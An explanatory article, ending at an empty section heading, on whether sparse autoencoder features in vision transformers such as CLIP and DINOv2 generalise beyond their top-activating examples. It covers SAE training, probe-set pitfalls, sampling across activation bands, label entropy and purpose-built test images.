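# Do sparse autoencoder features in vision transformers generalise beyond their training examples?

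## What these features are and what it means for one to generalise

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts a picture into square patches and processes them together. Internally, it uses long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the few images that activate it most. For example, if the top nine images all show a school bus, they call it the "school bus" feature.

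The name is then based on nine pictures, but the feature may also be active on thousands that nobody has looked at and on others that nobody has collected yet. The question of generalisation is whether the name also fits those pictures. Asking it properly requires knowing where a feature comes from, starting with the transformer.

### From a picture to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard vision transformer design. The network divides a picture into patches. For example, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the "Base" size of the network. The network adds a learned position vector to each patch's vector, since nothing else would mark where the patch was in the picture. It also places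 an extra vector, the class token, before the patch vectors. The class token starts out the same for every picture.

These 197 vectors pass through 12 layers. In each layer, an attention step adds to each vector a weighted mix of all the others, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the class token summarises the whole picture, and the patch tokens are still one vector per square.

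A patch token describes more than its own square because attention mixes in information from the rest of the image. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) gave CLIP models two crops of the same picture, shifted by one patch, and compared the tokens for the pixels that both crops shared. A few tokens with unusually large values, which earlier work had linked to information about the whole image, appeared on different squares in the two crops. A feature that activates on a background patch may therefore be responding to something elsewhere in the picture.

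### Two ways to train the backbone

The backbone is the pretrained ViT under study, and two families of backbone recur in this literature. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced the first, CLIP, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million pictures with text from the internet, using 500,000 search queries and keeping at most 20,000 pairs for each. They then trained an image network and a text network together. Each training step uses 32,768 pairs and moves each picture's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of the other 32,767. Training therefore favours placing two pictures close together when their captions are similar, even if the pictures look nothing alike.

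DINOv2 is trained without text or labels. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained it on 142 million images using two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The teacher is a moving average of past versions of the student. In one task, the copies receive different crops of the same picture, and the student has to match the teacher's output for the class token. In the other, the student receives the picture with some patches masked and has to match the teacher's output for those patches. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a successor, also trained without supervision, with both the model and the dataset an order of magnitude larger.

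The training objectives of CLIP and DINOv2 make it plausible that CLIP's features follow meaning and DINOv2's follow appearance, but they do not establish this for any given feature.

### The autoencoder

An SAE takes one token vector $x$ from a chosen layer of the frozen backbone. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the plainest version, which encodes and then decodes:

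$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that feature's direction, the vector it contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The two $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimises

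$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the activations, so the loss rises when the model uses many features or uses them strongly, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The dictionary has far more features than the input vector has numbers. Stevens and colleagues use 24,576 features for vectors of 768 numbers. PatchSAE, the model in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024), has 49,152 features.

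Most later variants change how the SAE enforces sparsity. The TopK version, which dates back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), keeps the $k$ largest activations, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applies TopK to language models and gives two reasons for the change: the penalty shrinks every active feature towards zero, and $k$ fixes the number of active features directly. BatchTopK, which Ro and colleagues use with $k = 30$, applies the limit across a batch, so one vector may use more than 30 features and another fewer. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) also describes JumpReLU, which has a learned threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger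 ones.

As a small example with invented values, suppose the backbone's vectors had three numbers and the dictionary had four features. One patch gives $x = (5, 3, 3)$, and subtracting $b_{\mathrm{dec}} = (1, 2, 0)$ leaves $(4, 1, 3)$. Let each row of the encoder equal the direction of its feature, and let every entry of $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ be −0.5.

| Feature | Direction | Product with (4, 1, 3) | After adding −0.5 | Activation, ReLU | Activation, TopK with k = 1 |
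|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−1, 0, 0) | −4 | −4.5 | 0 | 0 |

For feature A the product is 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 5. The ReLU decoder reconstructs the input as 4.5 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) + 0.5 × (0, 1, 0) + (1, 2, 0) = (4.6, 2.5, 2.7), close to the original (5, 3, 3). The squared error is 0.5. The activations sum to 5, so with $\lambda = 0.02$ the penalty is 0.1 and the total loss is 0.6. TopK keeps only A, so the reconstruction is (4.6, 2, 2.7) and the squared error rises to 1.25.

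With the same patch and the same weights, feature B is weakly active under ReLU but inactive under TopK, because feature A scored higher. A feature in a TopK model can be inactive because its concept is missing from the image, or merely because $k$ other features scored higher.

An SAE can be trained on either class tokens or patch tokens. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) report in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that most vision SAEs have been trained on whole-image vectors such as the class token, as the first one on a CLIP transformer was. With an SAE trained on patch tokens, a researcher can overlay the activations on the image as a heat map. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) train both kinds on DINOv3 and on SigLIP 2, a more recent backbone than CLIP that learns from images with text. They describe class-token features as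 more complex because the class token gathers information from many patches and is closer to the model's predictions.

The loss used to train an SAE has no term for human concepts. Chiaburu and colleagues list the usual aims of SAE training: more features than dimensions, directions nearly at right angles, and few features active at once. They argue that these conditions may be necessary for features to match human concepts but are not sufficient. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each vector its own entry. Its features would be memorised examples, and none would generalise. Real SAEs are far from that extreme, but a good reconstruction score does not by itself show how far.

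### Three sets of images

Discussions of whether a feature goes beyond "its training images" often run together three different collections.

The backbone's training images, 400 million for CLIP and 142 million for DINOv2, determine which vector it assigns to any picture. The SAE is usually trained on a much smaller set of images, which determines the directions in its dictionary. Stevens and colleagues used 100 million patch vectors from ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and Ro and colleagues used four random patches from each photograph in ImageNet-1K's training set. The probe set is the collection of images that a researcher searches for a feature's strongest examples. It determines which examples the researcher sees but has no effect on the feature. The probe set is often ImageNet-1K too, which is why it gets confused with the SAE's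 training set.

CLIP was trained on roughly 300 times as many pictures as an ImageNet-trained SAE, which is why a feature can respond to things absent from its SAE's training data. Suppose the SAE's training images include photographs of school buses but no drawings of them, and that CLIP has learned from its hundreds of millions of captioned pictures to give photographed and drawn buses vectors with a large component in the same direction. The SAE can learn that direction from the photographs alone. When it later receives a drawing's vector, its encoder applies the same calculation as before, and the feature fires because CLIP has given the drawing a large component in that direction.

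The toy dictionary illustrates both this step and its risk. Suppose a new picture gives $x = (5, -1, 3)$, which becomes $(4, -3, 3)$ after the offset. Feature A's product is again 5 and its activation again 4.5, exactly as for the first patch, because A's encoder row has a zero where the two vectors differ. Ignoring that middle number is useful if it records something like drawing style, but a problem if it separates buses from something unrelated. The reconstruction is (4.6, 2, 2.7), with a squared error of 9.25, so a feature can fire at full strength on a picture that the dictionary as a whole describes badly. The training loss penalises such errors only on the SAE's own training images.

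The SAE's training data can also distort a feature's direction. If every school bus in the training photographs stood on asphalt, a single direction combining bus and asphalt would reconstruct those photographs well, using one activation instead of the two that separate features would need. Klotz and colleagues list this merging of co-occurring concepts among the known failures of SAEs. Such a feature would seem to represent only buses when tested on ImageNet, but might be less reliable on a toy bus on a carpet.

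The features an SAE finds depend on how it is trained as well as on the backbone. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same language model and the same data, changing only the random starting weights. For an SAE with 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across different starts. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* finds that the choice of training data also affects the features. Both papers study language models, and the figure for a ViT could well differ. Still, it is safer to treat a feature as one SAE's way of dividing up the backbone's activity than as a concept in the backbone itself.

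The three collections also make "new" ambiguous. To build the DINOv2 training set, Oquab and colleagues took existing research datasets and searched the web for similar images. They used a set of about 6,000 bird photographs to find a million web images, and a set of car photographs to find another million. They removed near-duplicates of benchmark test images. Even so, when a DINOv2 feature from an ImageNet SAE works on that bird dataset, the images are new to the SAE but belong to a domain that the backbone's training data covered heavily.

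### What it would mean to generalise

The scope of a feature is the full range of images on which it fires, including images outside the probe set. For an SAE on patch tokens, feature $j$ has the scope

$$\{\, I : f_j(x_p) > 0 \ \text{for at least one patch } p \text{ of image } I \,\}.$$

Nobody can list this set, since it includes pictures that do not exist yet. A test can only sample from it. The top examples are a very particular sample: if a feature fires on 12,000 images of a probe set, the nine strongest make up less than one in a thousand. The threshold of zero is a convention, which Klotz and colleagues also adopt when they compare features with labels, and a stricter threshold gives a narrower scope. (The "information scope" of Ro and colleagues is a different quantity. It measures how much of a single picture a feature draws on.)

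Asking whether a feature generalises can mean three things, and each calls for its own evidence.

**Does the feature keep its meaning on new images?** To test this, the researcher keeps the name chosen from the probe set and gathers pictures that were in neither that set nor the SAE's training data. Some show school buses, and others are near misses such as city buses and yellow taxis. The researcher then measures the feature's recall (the share of school bus pictures on which it fires) and precision (the share of pictures it fires on that show a school bus), and compares both with the same rates on the original images.

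Precision depends on how common buses are in the test images. A feature that fires on 90% of bus pictures and 1% of all others has a precision of about 99% when half the pictures show buses, but about 8% when one in a thousand does. A fall in precision from one dataset to another may be due only to a different mix of images.

Images can also be new to different degrees. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) uses four collections that share ImageNet's labels: new photographs, pencil sketches, natural photographs that act as adversarial cases, and artistic renditions. A feature might generalise to the new photographs but not to the sketches. The paper trains a classifier on the SAE's features together, which tests the dictionary as a whole, so whether a single feature generalises has to be measured separately. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025),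 in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, set a similar standard for language models. They look for features that stay abstract across domains, even when the same concept appears in different forms.

**Is its meaning wider than its top examples suggest?** Here the feature is fixed, but its name can change. For example, the nine pictures that activate the feature most strongly might show school buses, while taxis and diggers activate it more weakly. "Large yellow vehicle" would then be a better name. Testing this requires a random sample of the pictures on which the feature fires, from the weakest activations to the strongest, and a count of how many fit each candidate name. It also requires checking whether the feature fires on pictures chosen because they fit the wider name.

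Without that second check, names tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a language feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored well because the scoring method mostly rewarded covering the cases where the feature fired, and hardly penalised covering the many where it did not. The first two questions can also have different answers for the same feature. A feature named "school bus" may fire on every new school bus, and so seem to confirm its name, only because school buses are yellow.

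Suppose the bus feature also fires on brick chimneys. Its scope is then much wider than its top examples, but that is no sign of abstraction, because the feature may be polysemantic, meaning that it fires on unrelated things. The description "bus or chimney" covers every case, but a long enough list joined by "or" could cover any set of pictures. A single description without an "or" would show that the feature represents one concept if it were fixed before the test and correctly predicted that the feature fires on unseen pictures of both kinds and stays inactive on near misses.

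Choosing between single concepts can be just as hard. Ro and colleagues give the example of a feature labelled "dog", which might respond to the whole animal or only to the texture of fur. More photographs of furry dogs will not distinguish the two, but a picture of a fur rug or a short-haired dog might.

Judging whether a feature generalises also means checking the other features in the dictionary. An SAE may divide one concept among several features (splitting), or a general feature may fail to fire where a more specific one fires instead (absorption). A bus feature that does not fire on double-deckers looks narrow when considered alone. If a double-decker feature fires on exactly those pictures, the gap may come from how this SAE divided its dictionary, and the backbone may well treat all buses alike.

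## Reading the top examples and what they leave out

Naming a feature from its top examples takes a few minutes. A researcher ranks the images in the probe set by how strongly the feature fires on them, looks at the top 9 to 16, and writes down what they have in common.

An SAE on patch tokens gives one activation per patch, so ranking images requires combining these into one number per image. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* uses the average over patches. Suppose a bus feature fires at 8 on a single patch of a street scene and at 0.5 on 100 patches of a close-up. The street scene has the higher maximum, but its average over 196 patches is 0.04, against 0.26 for the close-up. Averaging therefore favours images that the concept fills, and a distant bus may never appear among the top examples. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features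 via Steering* (2026) also tries covering the patches where the feature is silent and overlaying the activations as a heat map. Both methods direct attention to the patches where the feature fires, but what made it fire may be elsewhere in the image.

Chiaburu and colleagues use a language model to name features. For each feature, they take the ten images that activate it most strongly and give the model captions and activations for the patches of five of them. The model proposes a concept, and a second call then predicts the activations on the other five images and on five random ones. A feature that rarely fires is mostly inactive on the random images, so the test includes almost no images that activate it weakly or moderately.

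Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, make the same complaint about studies that ask people whether a name fits the images that activate a feature most strongly. Such a study measures only how many of those images fit the name. It leaves out weaker activations and images that fit the name but do not activate the feature. They call this measure recall, because they treat the activations as the truth and the name as a prediction. In the terms used above, it is precision over a small part of the activation range.

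### Fry's Italy and Harry Potter

A person can learn a lot about a feature from a grid of 16 top images. In 2024 Hugo Fry trained one of the first SAEs on a vision transformer, with 65,536 features, using ImageNet-1K and the class token from a late layer of CLIP's ViT-Large. Some features looked like ordinary object detectors, such as one for mushrooms and one for border terriers. Others had top images that shared no single object. Fry found features for taxidermy, for animals eating other animals, and for the First World War, with an ocean liner and a biplane among the top images. The grid for a "Turkey" feature included a yellow Turkish school bus.

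The top images for the feature that Fry named "Italy" included Italian writing, several ambulances, and a photograph of a dog. The photograph's only obvious connection with Italy is a watermark with a web address ending in ".it". The top images for the "Harry Potter" feature included a surprising number of bridges.

Fry attributes the ambulances and bridges to ImageNet's contents, which is plausible. ImageNet has classes for ambulances and several kinds of bridge, but none for Italy or Harry Potter, so a feature for either can only show up through the images ImageNet does contain. An ambulance photographed in Italy has Italian words on its side, and the best-known train journey in the Harry Potter films crosses a viaduct, which is an ImageNet class.

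The grid alone does not establish that the feature represents "Italy". A feature for emergency vehicles and printed lettering would also produce ambulances, signs and a watermark. The dog photograph is the best evidence for "Italy" because it is hard to explain otherwise, but it is only one picture.

Fry also chose these examples as favourites. The vast majority of the SAE's features fired very rarely, on images with no apparent connection, and their encoder directions were so similar that Fry treats them all as a single feature. The gallery is therefore good evidence that some features have coherent and surprisingly abstract top images, but poor evidence about a feature picked at random.

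### When the probe set lacks the concept

A ranking always produces 16 images, even if the probe set has no example of the concept. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) tested such a case in *CLIP-Dissect*, using single neurons in the final layer of ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier. Each of these neurons stands for one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so its correct name is the name of the class. Their probe set was CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures that contains no dogs or birds.

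The images that most strongly activated two heron neurons showed dolphins and dinosaurs, so anyone naming those neurons from the grid of top images would have mislabelled them.

CLIP-Dissect got both right. It compares the top images with CLIP's scores for a long list of candidate words instead of describing what the images show, and a picture of a dolphin can match "heron" slightly better than most other pictures do. With CIFAR-100 as the probe set, the method found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. Even so, the probe set made a large difference. When Oikarinen and Weng let the method choose among the 1,000 class names for the same network, it named 95% of the neurons correctly with ImageNet's validation images and 46% with CIFAR-100.

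Fry's ambulances are a milder case of the same problem. ImageNet has some Italian things, but the wrong selection of them.

A low maximum activation is one warning sign. *From What to How* (2025) compares several simple statistics of SAE components in CLIP with how similar each component's top images are. The average activation on the top five images tracked that similarity more closely than how often the component fired or its average activation over the whole dataset. If a feature's top images in a probe set are buses, but they activate it only weakly compared with other features in the dictionary, the feature may well represent something other than buses.

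The obvious remedy is to search more than one collection. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) searched four collections of text for the ten sentences that most strongly activated each feature in language models. Some features had fewer than ten activating sentences in a given collection, so a name based on that collection alone would have had little evidence behind it. For an SAE on a ViT, sensible additions to ImageNet would be drawings, scanned documents, film stills and uncurated web images.

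A separate top list for each collection is better than a merged one, because one collection can take all 16 places in a merged list. Adding more images does not automatically help either. When Oikarinen and Weng added a second dataset to the ImageNet validation images, accuracy went from 95.0% to 95.4%. The validation images already contained every class they were looking for.

### The size of the slice

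Even with a perfect probe set, the grid contains only a small fraction of the images that activate a feature. The more often the feature fires, the smaller that fraction is, as these figures for ImageNet-1K's 1.28 million training photographs show.

| Share of images on which the feature fires | Number of images | Share of those shown in the top 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 128,000 | 0.0125% |
| 1% | 12,800 | 0.125% |
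| 0.1% | 1,280 | 1.25% |
| 0.01% | 128 | 12.5% |
| 0.001% | about 13 | all of them |

For a very rare feature, the grid shows every image in the probe set that activates it. The grid leaves out the most for broad features, which are also the most likely to need an abstract name. Fry points out that 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a general dog feature would fire on more than one image in ten and belong in the first row of the table.

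Researchers first studied whether the hidden 99.9% resembles the grid by looking at single neurons. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng took the neurons that had seemed easiest to interpret in two convolutional networks and drew random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of each neuron's activations. The names mostly fitted the images from the top 0.1%, but those from the top 1% and 5% began to show quite different things that were only loosely related to the name. Names for colours continued to fit better than names for objects.

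Some of that drift follows from how few images each class has. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of each class, which is 0.1% of the total. Even if a neuron detected school buses perfectly, at least 90% of its top 1% of images would have to show something else. Colours are less limited because they appear in images of many classes. Oikarinen and Weng say that the result is partly to be expected for this reason.

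The evidence in their later paper, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), is harder to explain away. They divided each neuron's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into eight equal steps and counted which classes appeared in each. One neuron near the end of ResNet-50 responded to snowmobiles, skis and sleds at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Methods that used only the top images identified the snow-related classes but missed the dogs. Another neuron responded to birds throughout its range, but different kinds of bird were most common at different levels.

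To measure how much weaker activations matter to the network, they also set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on every validation image. On average, a neuron's 15 strongest images accounted for 0.258% of its total effect, and its 100 strongest for 1.522%. Strong images had more effect than others, since 15 images are only 0.03% of the set, but even the top 10% accounted for less than a third of the effect. A name that fits only the top images therefore doesn't describe most of what the neuron does.

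La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, looked more closely at weak activations. They grouped each neuron's non-zero activations into five clusters, from weakest to strongest. For each cluster, they searched for the combination of up to three labelled concepts that best matched where the neuron fired. In the last layer of a ResNet-18, the weakest cluster usually got a label such as "black or blue or grey".

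A colour label might mean that the neuron detects colours. To test this, La Rosa and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks, whose neurons detect nothing in particular, and got the same kind of label for every cluster. They concluded that the search defaults to these labels when activations are random. By that standard, 93% of the weakest clusters in the trained network had no specific content, compared with 37% of the next weakest and almost none in the three stronger groups.

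Above the noise level, La Rosa and colleagues found two patterns. Some neurons became more specific as activation rose. One responded to streets throughout its range, but in increasingly particular settings. Other neurons responded to different subjects at different activation levels, such as one whose clusters matched windmills, closets and amusement parks. After inspecting 128 neurons by eye, they judged that about 85% fired on unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. An earlier study had put the figure at 31% for the highest activations alone. La Rosa and colleagues warn that such judgements are subjective, and their standard was strict, since one unrelated cluster out of five was enough for a neuron to count.

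### How much of this applies to SAE features

SAE features should do better than neurons, because a layer with one or two thousand neurons has to represent far more concepts than that, and a dictionary of 65,536 features is meant to separate them. When Fry compared the two directly, the neurons in CLIP's layers typically combined three or four unrelated things in their top images and were much harder to interpret than the SAE's features.

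ResNet neurons and SAE features also differ at the low end of their activation range. A ResNet neuron is slightly active on nearly every image, and the cluster of weakest activations that La Rosa and colleagues studied covered almost the whole dataset. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most images, so much of what they classed as noise would probably fall below an SAE's threshold. The figures of 93% and 85% therefore should not be applied to SAE features.

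Vision transformers have this problem too. For neurons in the last block of a ViT-B/16, Oikarinen and Weng compared CLIP-Dissect's names with descriptions fitted to the whole range of activations. On unseen images, activations predicted from the fitted descriptions had a correlation of 0.35 with the actual ones, compared with 0.17 for CLIP-Dissect's names. Some of the gain may come from length, because the fitted descriptions could combine up to ten weighted concepts and CLIP-Dissect gives only one.

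Most of the evidence on SAE features comes from language models. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) used an odd-one-out test in which people saw several texts that activated a feature and one that did not, and had to pick out the one that did not. Average accuracy was 65% over 56 features, and rose to 78% when the activating texts came from the highest tenths of the activation range. For the features that people found easiest, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the low tenths. This suggests that people can interpret weak activations of some features but can barely interpret those of others.

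A variant of the test replaced the text on which the feature did not fire with one on which it fired at a different strength. People could hardly tell apart texts from neighbouring tenths of activation strength, but they did better as the gap widened. This is more consistent with a gradual change in content than with a sudden break.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) measured how using only the top examples affects the names given to features. It tested names for more than 500 features on 100 activating texts each, ten from each tenth of the activation range. Names that a language model derived from the top examples alone were concise and rarely covered texts on which the feature did not fire. But they missed more of the texts on which it did fire, and the share they missed grew as activation fell.

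*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), by contrast, reports that drawing examples from the top tenth gave better interpretations than drawing them evenly from the whole range. But the study also scored its interpretations on activating examples from the top fifth. If it used those scores to compare the two sampling methods, interpretations based on strong examples had an obvious advantage, and the result doesn't show which method works better for the lower four fifths. Sampling from the top tenth may still be good advice for someone who needs a short name quickly, since weak and noisy examples can confuse the model that writes the name.

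Sampling across the activation range is now common in work on language models. *DECODE* (2026), for instance, takes five examples from each quarter of the range. Work on vision is less advanced. *ConceptScope* (2025) sorts the images on which a vision SAE's feature fires into 100 groups by activation, then uses CLIP to check whether groups with higher activation match the class name better. This tests the whole range, but averaging within groups can hide a minority of unrelated images. Gu and colleagues found that showing low-activation images beside the top ones made it easier to predict a feature's response to new images. None of these studies measures how often a ViT feature changes its meaning between its strongest and weakest images, so for now researchers have to check each feature individually.

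### A wider concept, a second concept or noise

Checking one feature takes perhaps 150 images. The researcher sorts all the images on which the feature fires by activation, splits them into ten equal bands, draws ten at random from each, and adds random images from the probe set as a control. Whoever describes the images should see them in shuffled order, without the activations, because someone who knows that an image ranked highly can easily find the expected concept in it.

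Bands with equal numbers of images can miss a feature's strongest activations. If a feature fires on 12,800 images, the top band of ten holds 1,280, and ten random draws from it will probably include none of the 16 images in the grid. Activations also tend to cluster near zero, so most of the ten bands may cover weak activations. Equal steps in activation, as in the eight-step charts for ResNet-50, cover the upper range better but leave few images in the top steps. Looking at the grid as well as the bands solves most of these problems.

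Suppose three features have identical grids of top examples, each showing 16 school buses. The invented counts below cover 20 images from each feature's weakest activation band and 20 random images.

| | School bus | Other large yellow vehicle | Brick chimney | No common theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 3 | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Feature 2 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 5 |
| Feature 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Random images | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

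Feature 1 looks like a wider concept, "large yellow vehicle". If it is, the share of school buses should fall gradually from the top band to the weakest as the share of diggers and yellow lorries rises. Feature 2 is polysemantic, since its weak images resemble each other but not the images in the grid. Feature 3 is close to noise in this band, since its images are about as varied as the random ones. "School bus" may still be a good name for Feature 3 above some activation level, and the researcher should report that level along with the name.

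The control row matters because people are good at finding themes, even in random images. ImageNet has so many dogs that a random handful of its images will often include two or three. Without the control, a researcher could easily report "dogs" as the second meaning of a feature whose weak activations are random. La Rosa and colleagues used untrained networks for the same purpose.

Real cases can be less clear than the table. Oikarinen and Weng describe one neuron as having two distinct roles, responding to snow at its highest activations and dogs at lower ones, and they may be right. But dogs pull sleds, which also activate this neuron strongly. A single theme of dog-sledding might cover the whole range if the weaker images are mostly huskies outdoors, but not if they include beagles on sofas. Looking at more of the weak images would do much to settle which description is right.

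If a second concept makes up 5% of a band, 20 random images have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing no example of it, and 60 images have about a 5% chance. Careful labelling quickly becomes expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three people label every image in a dataset for one neuron and one name would cost about $600. They instead sample more often the images that should affect the result most, based on the activation and an automatic guess at whether the concept is present, and then correct for the uneven sampling. This gave the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels. The method works only once there is a name to test, so a researcher still needs the even sample to find candidate names.

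### Label entropy

When the probe set has class labels, a computer can do a rough version of this check for every feature in the dictionary. Label entropy measures how widely a feature's images spread over the classes. If $p_c$ is the share that belongs to class $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c .$$

A grid of 16 images might contain 8 ambulances, 4 fountains, 2 dogs and 2 bridges, which are shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75, which is between the values for three and four equally common classes. The entropy of such a grid ranges from 0, when all 16 images belong to one class, to 4, when each belongs to a different class.

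*FailSAE* (2026) counts images in this way to compute the shares. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, which takes the measure from Fry, sums activations instead. If each ambulance activates the feature at 10 and every other image at 5, ambulances account for 80 of a total of 120, and the entropy drops to 1.42. Weighting by activation gives strongly activating images more influence, which is a disadvantage for anyone interested in the weakly activating ones.

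Low entropy usually means that a feature follows one class. Both papers acknowledge that high entropy is ambiguous, because the feature may respond to a style that many classes share or may be noise. Fry's Italy feature and the rare features that fire on unrelated images would both have high entropy.

Label entropy can also be high when the images share a simple concept. A grid of 16 dogs of 16 different breeds has an entropy of 4, the same as a grid of 16 unrelated objects. Fry noticed that dog features had much higher entropy than features for other animals and objects, and suspected that the SAE had trouble separating the breeds. To account for related labels, the PatchSAE study also computes the standard deviation of the label numbers, which helps because ImageNet gives related classes nearby numbers. Labels spread evenly over the 118 consecutive numbers for dog breeds have a standard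 deviation of about 34, compared with about 289 for labels spread evenly over all 1,000 classes.

Entropy is more useful when computed separately for each activation band. In the invented table, Feature 2's weakest band would have fairly low entropy and a new dominant label, chimneys, if the probe set had a label for them. Feature 3's entropy would rise to about the level of random images. Feature 1's would rise part of the way, since diggers and lorries belong to several classes. A mixture of buses and noise could also produce this partial rise, so somebody still has to look at the pictures.

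### Synthesised images

Fry worried that a feature might be responding to something that merely tends to accompany the concept its grid appears to show. Klotz and colleagues found a clear example when they looked for the feature that best matched the label "sports ball" in a large set of annotated photographs. Its four strongest images were all about tennis. The feature may represent the ball, the sport, or the combination of court, racket and player. As with the dog and its fur, more photographs of the same kind would not separate these possibilities.

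Fry checked features by generating images for them instead of using the probe set. The method starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to make the feature fire more strongly. By coincidence, one of the features Fry tested was also about tennis. The generated image contained rackets, balls, a wristband and the letters "ATP" (Association of Tennis Professionals). These elements came from what CLIP had learned and from the feature's direction, not directly from any photograph, which makes "tennis" a much better name for the feature than "ball" or "racket". The letters are consistent with CLIP's training on captioned images, where "ATP" would often have appeared with pictures of professional tennis.

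Fry published such images for only three other features (border terriers, mushrooms and birds among branches) and found that the method takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings. La Rosa and colleagues add that the process is partly random, so two runs can give different images for the same neuron, and that it captures only a few of the patterns a neuron responds to. Newer methods avoid starting from arbitrary pixels. Gu and colleagues change one feature's strength in a real photograph's tokens and decode the result into a picture. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, a language model describes what appears when a feature is turned up on a blank white image.

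A generated image doesn't depend on the probe set, but it shows only what drives a feature to its maximum, which is an even more extreme case than the top 16 photographs. Fry's tennis image doesn't show whether the feature also fires, more weakly, on badminton, an empty hard court or anyone wearing a white wristband.

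## Testing a feature on images chosen for the purpose

The simplest way to learn whether a tennis feature also fires on badminton is to test it on photographs of badminton. Each photograph takes a fraction of a second to test, so most of the work is choosing them.

According to *Package saev*, OSU NLP Group's guide to the software that Stevens and colleagues used, the software records activations, trains the SAE, finds the 128 patches that most strongly activate each feature and saves the images they come from. The user then proposes what those images have in common and builds a dataset to test the proposal.

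### Instances and near misses

The test set needs examples of the proposed concept that differ in as many other ways as possible. For a school bus feature, these might include photographs from several angles, toy buses, cartoons and uncoloured drawings. The set also needs near misses, which are images that resemble the concept but aren't examples of it.

A picture is useful in the test if two plausible names for the feature make different predictions about it.

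| Picture | "School bus" | "Large yellow vehicle" | "Bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow digger | silent | fires | silent |
| Red double-decker | silent | silent | fires |
| Uncoloured drawing of a school bus | fires | silent | fires |
| Teapot | silent | silent | silent |

The teapot cannot separate the three names, so a hundred pictures of teapots would make the test larger but hardly more informative.

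Ordinary photographs differ in many ways at once, which makes a failure hard to interpret. A feature that fires on birds with striped bellies might really follow the species, or the kind of branch that the species sits on. Klotz and colleagues therefore built synthetic pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird's belly changing from solid to striped. They made one set of birds and one of everyday scenes, and used them to test SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2. If $b(x)$ is 1 when the feature fires on picture $x$ and 0 when it does not, the response to a pair is

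$$\delta = b(x_{\text{striped}}) - b(x_{\text{solid}}).$$

A feature for striped bellies should give +1 on most pairs, while a feature for the species or the branch should give 0, even if its activations match the label "striped belly" well in ordinary photographs. The method depends on the image generator changing only the stripes, but it may also alter the wing or the lighting.

### What counts as firing

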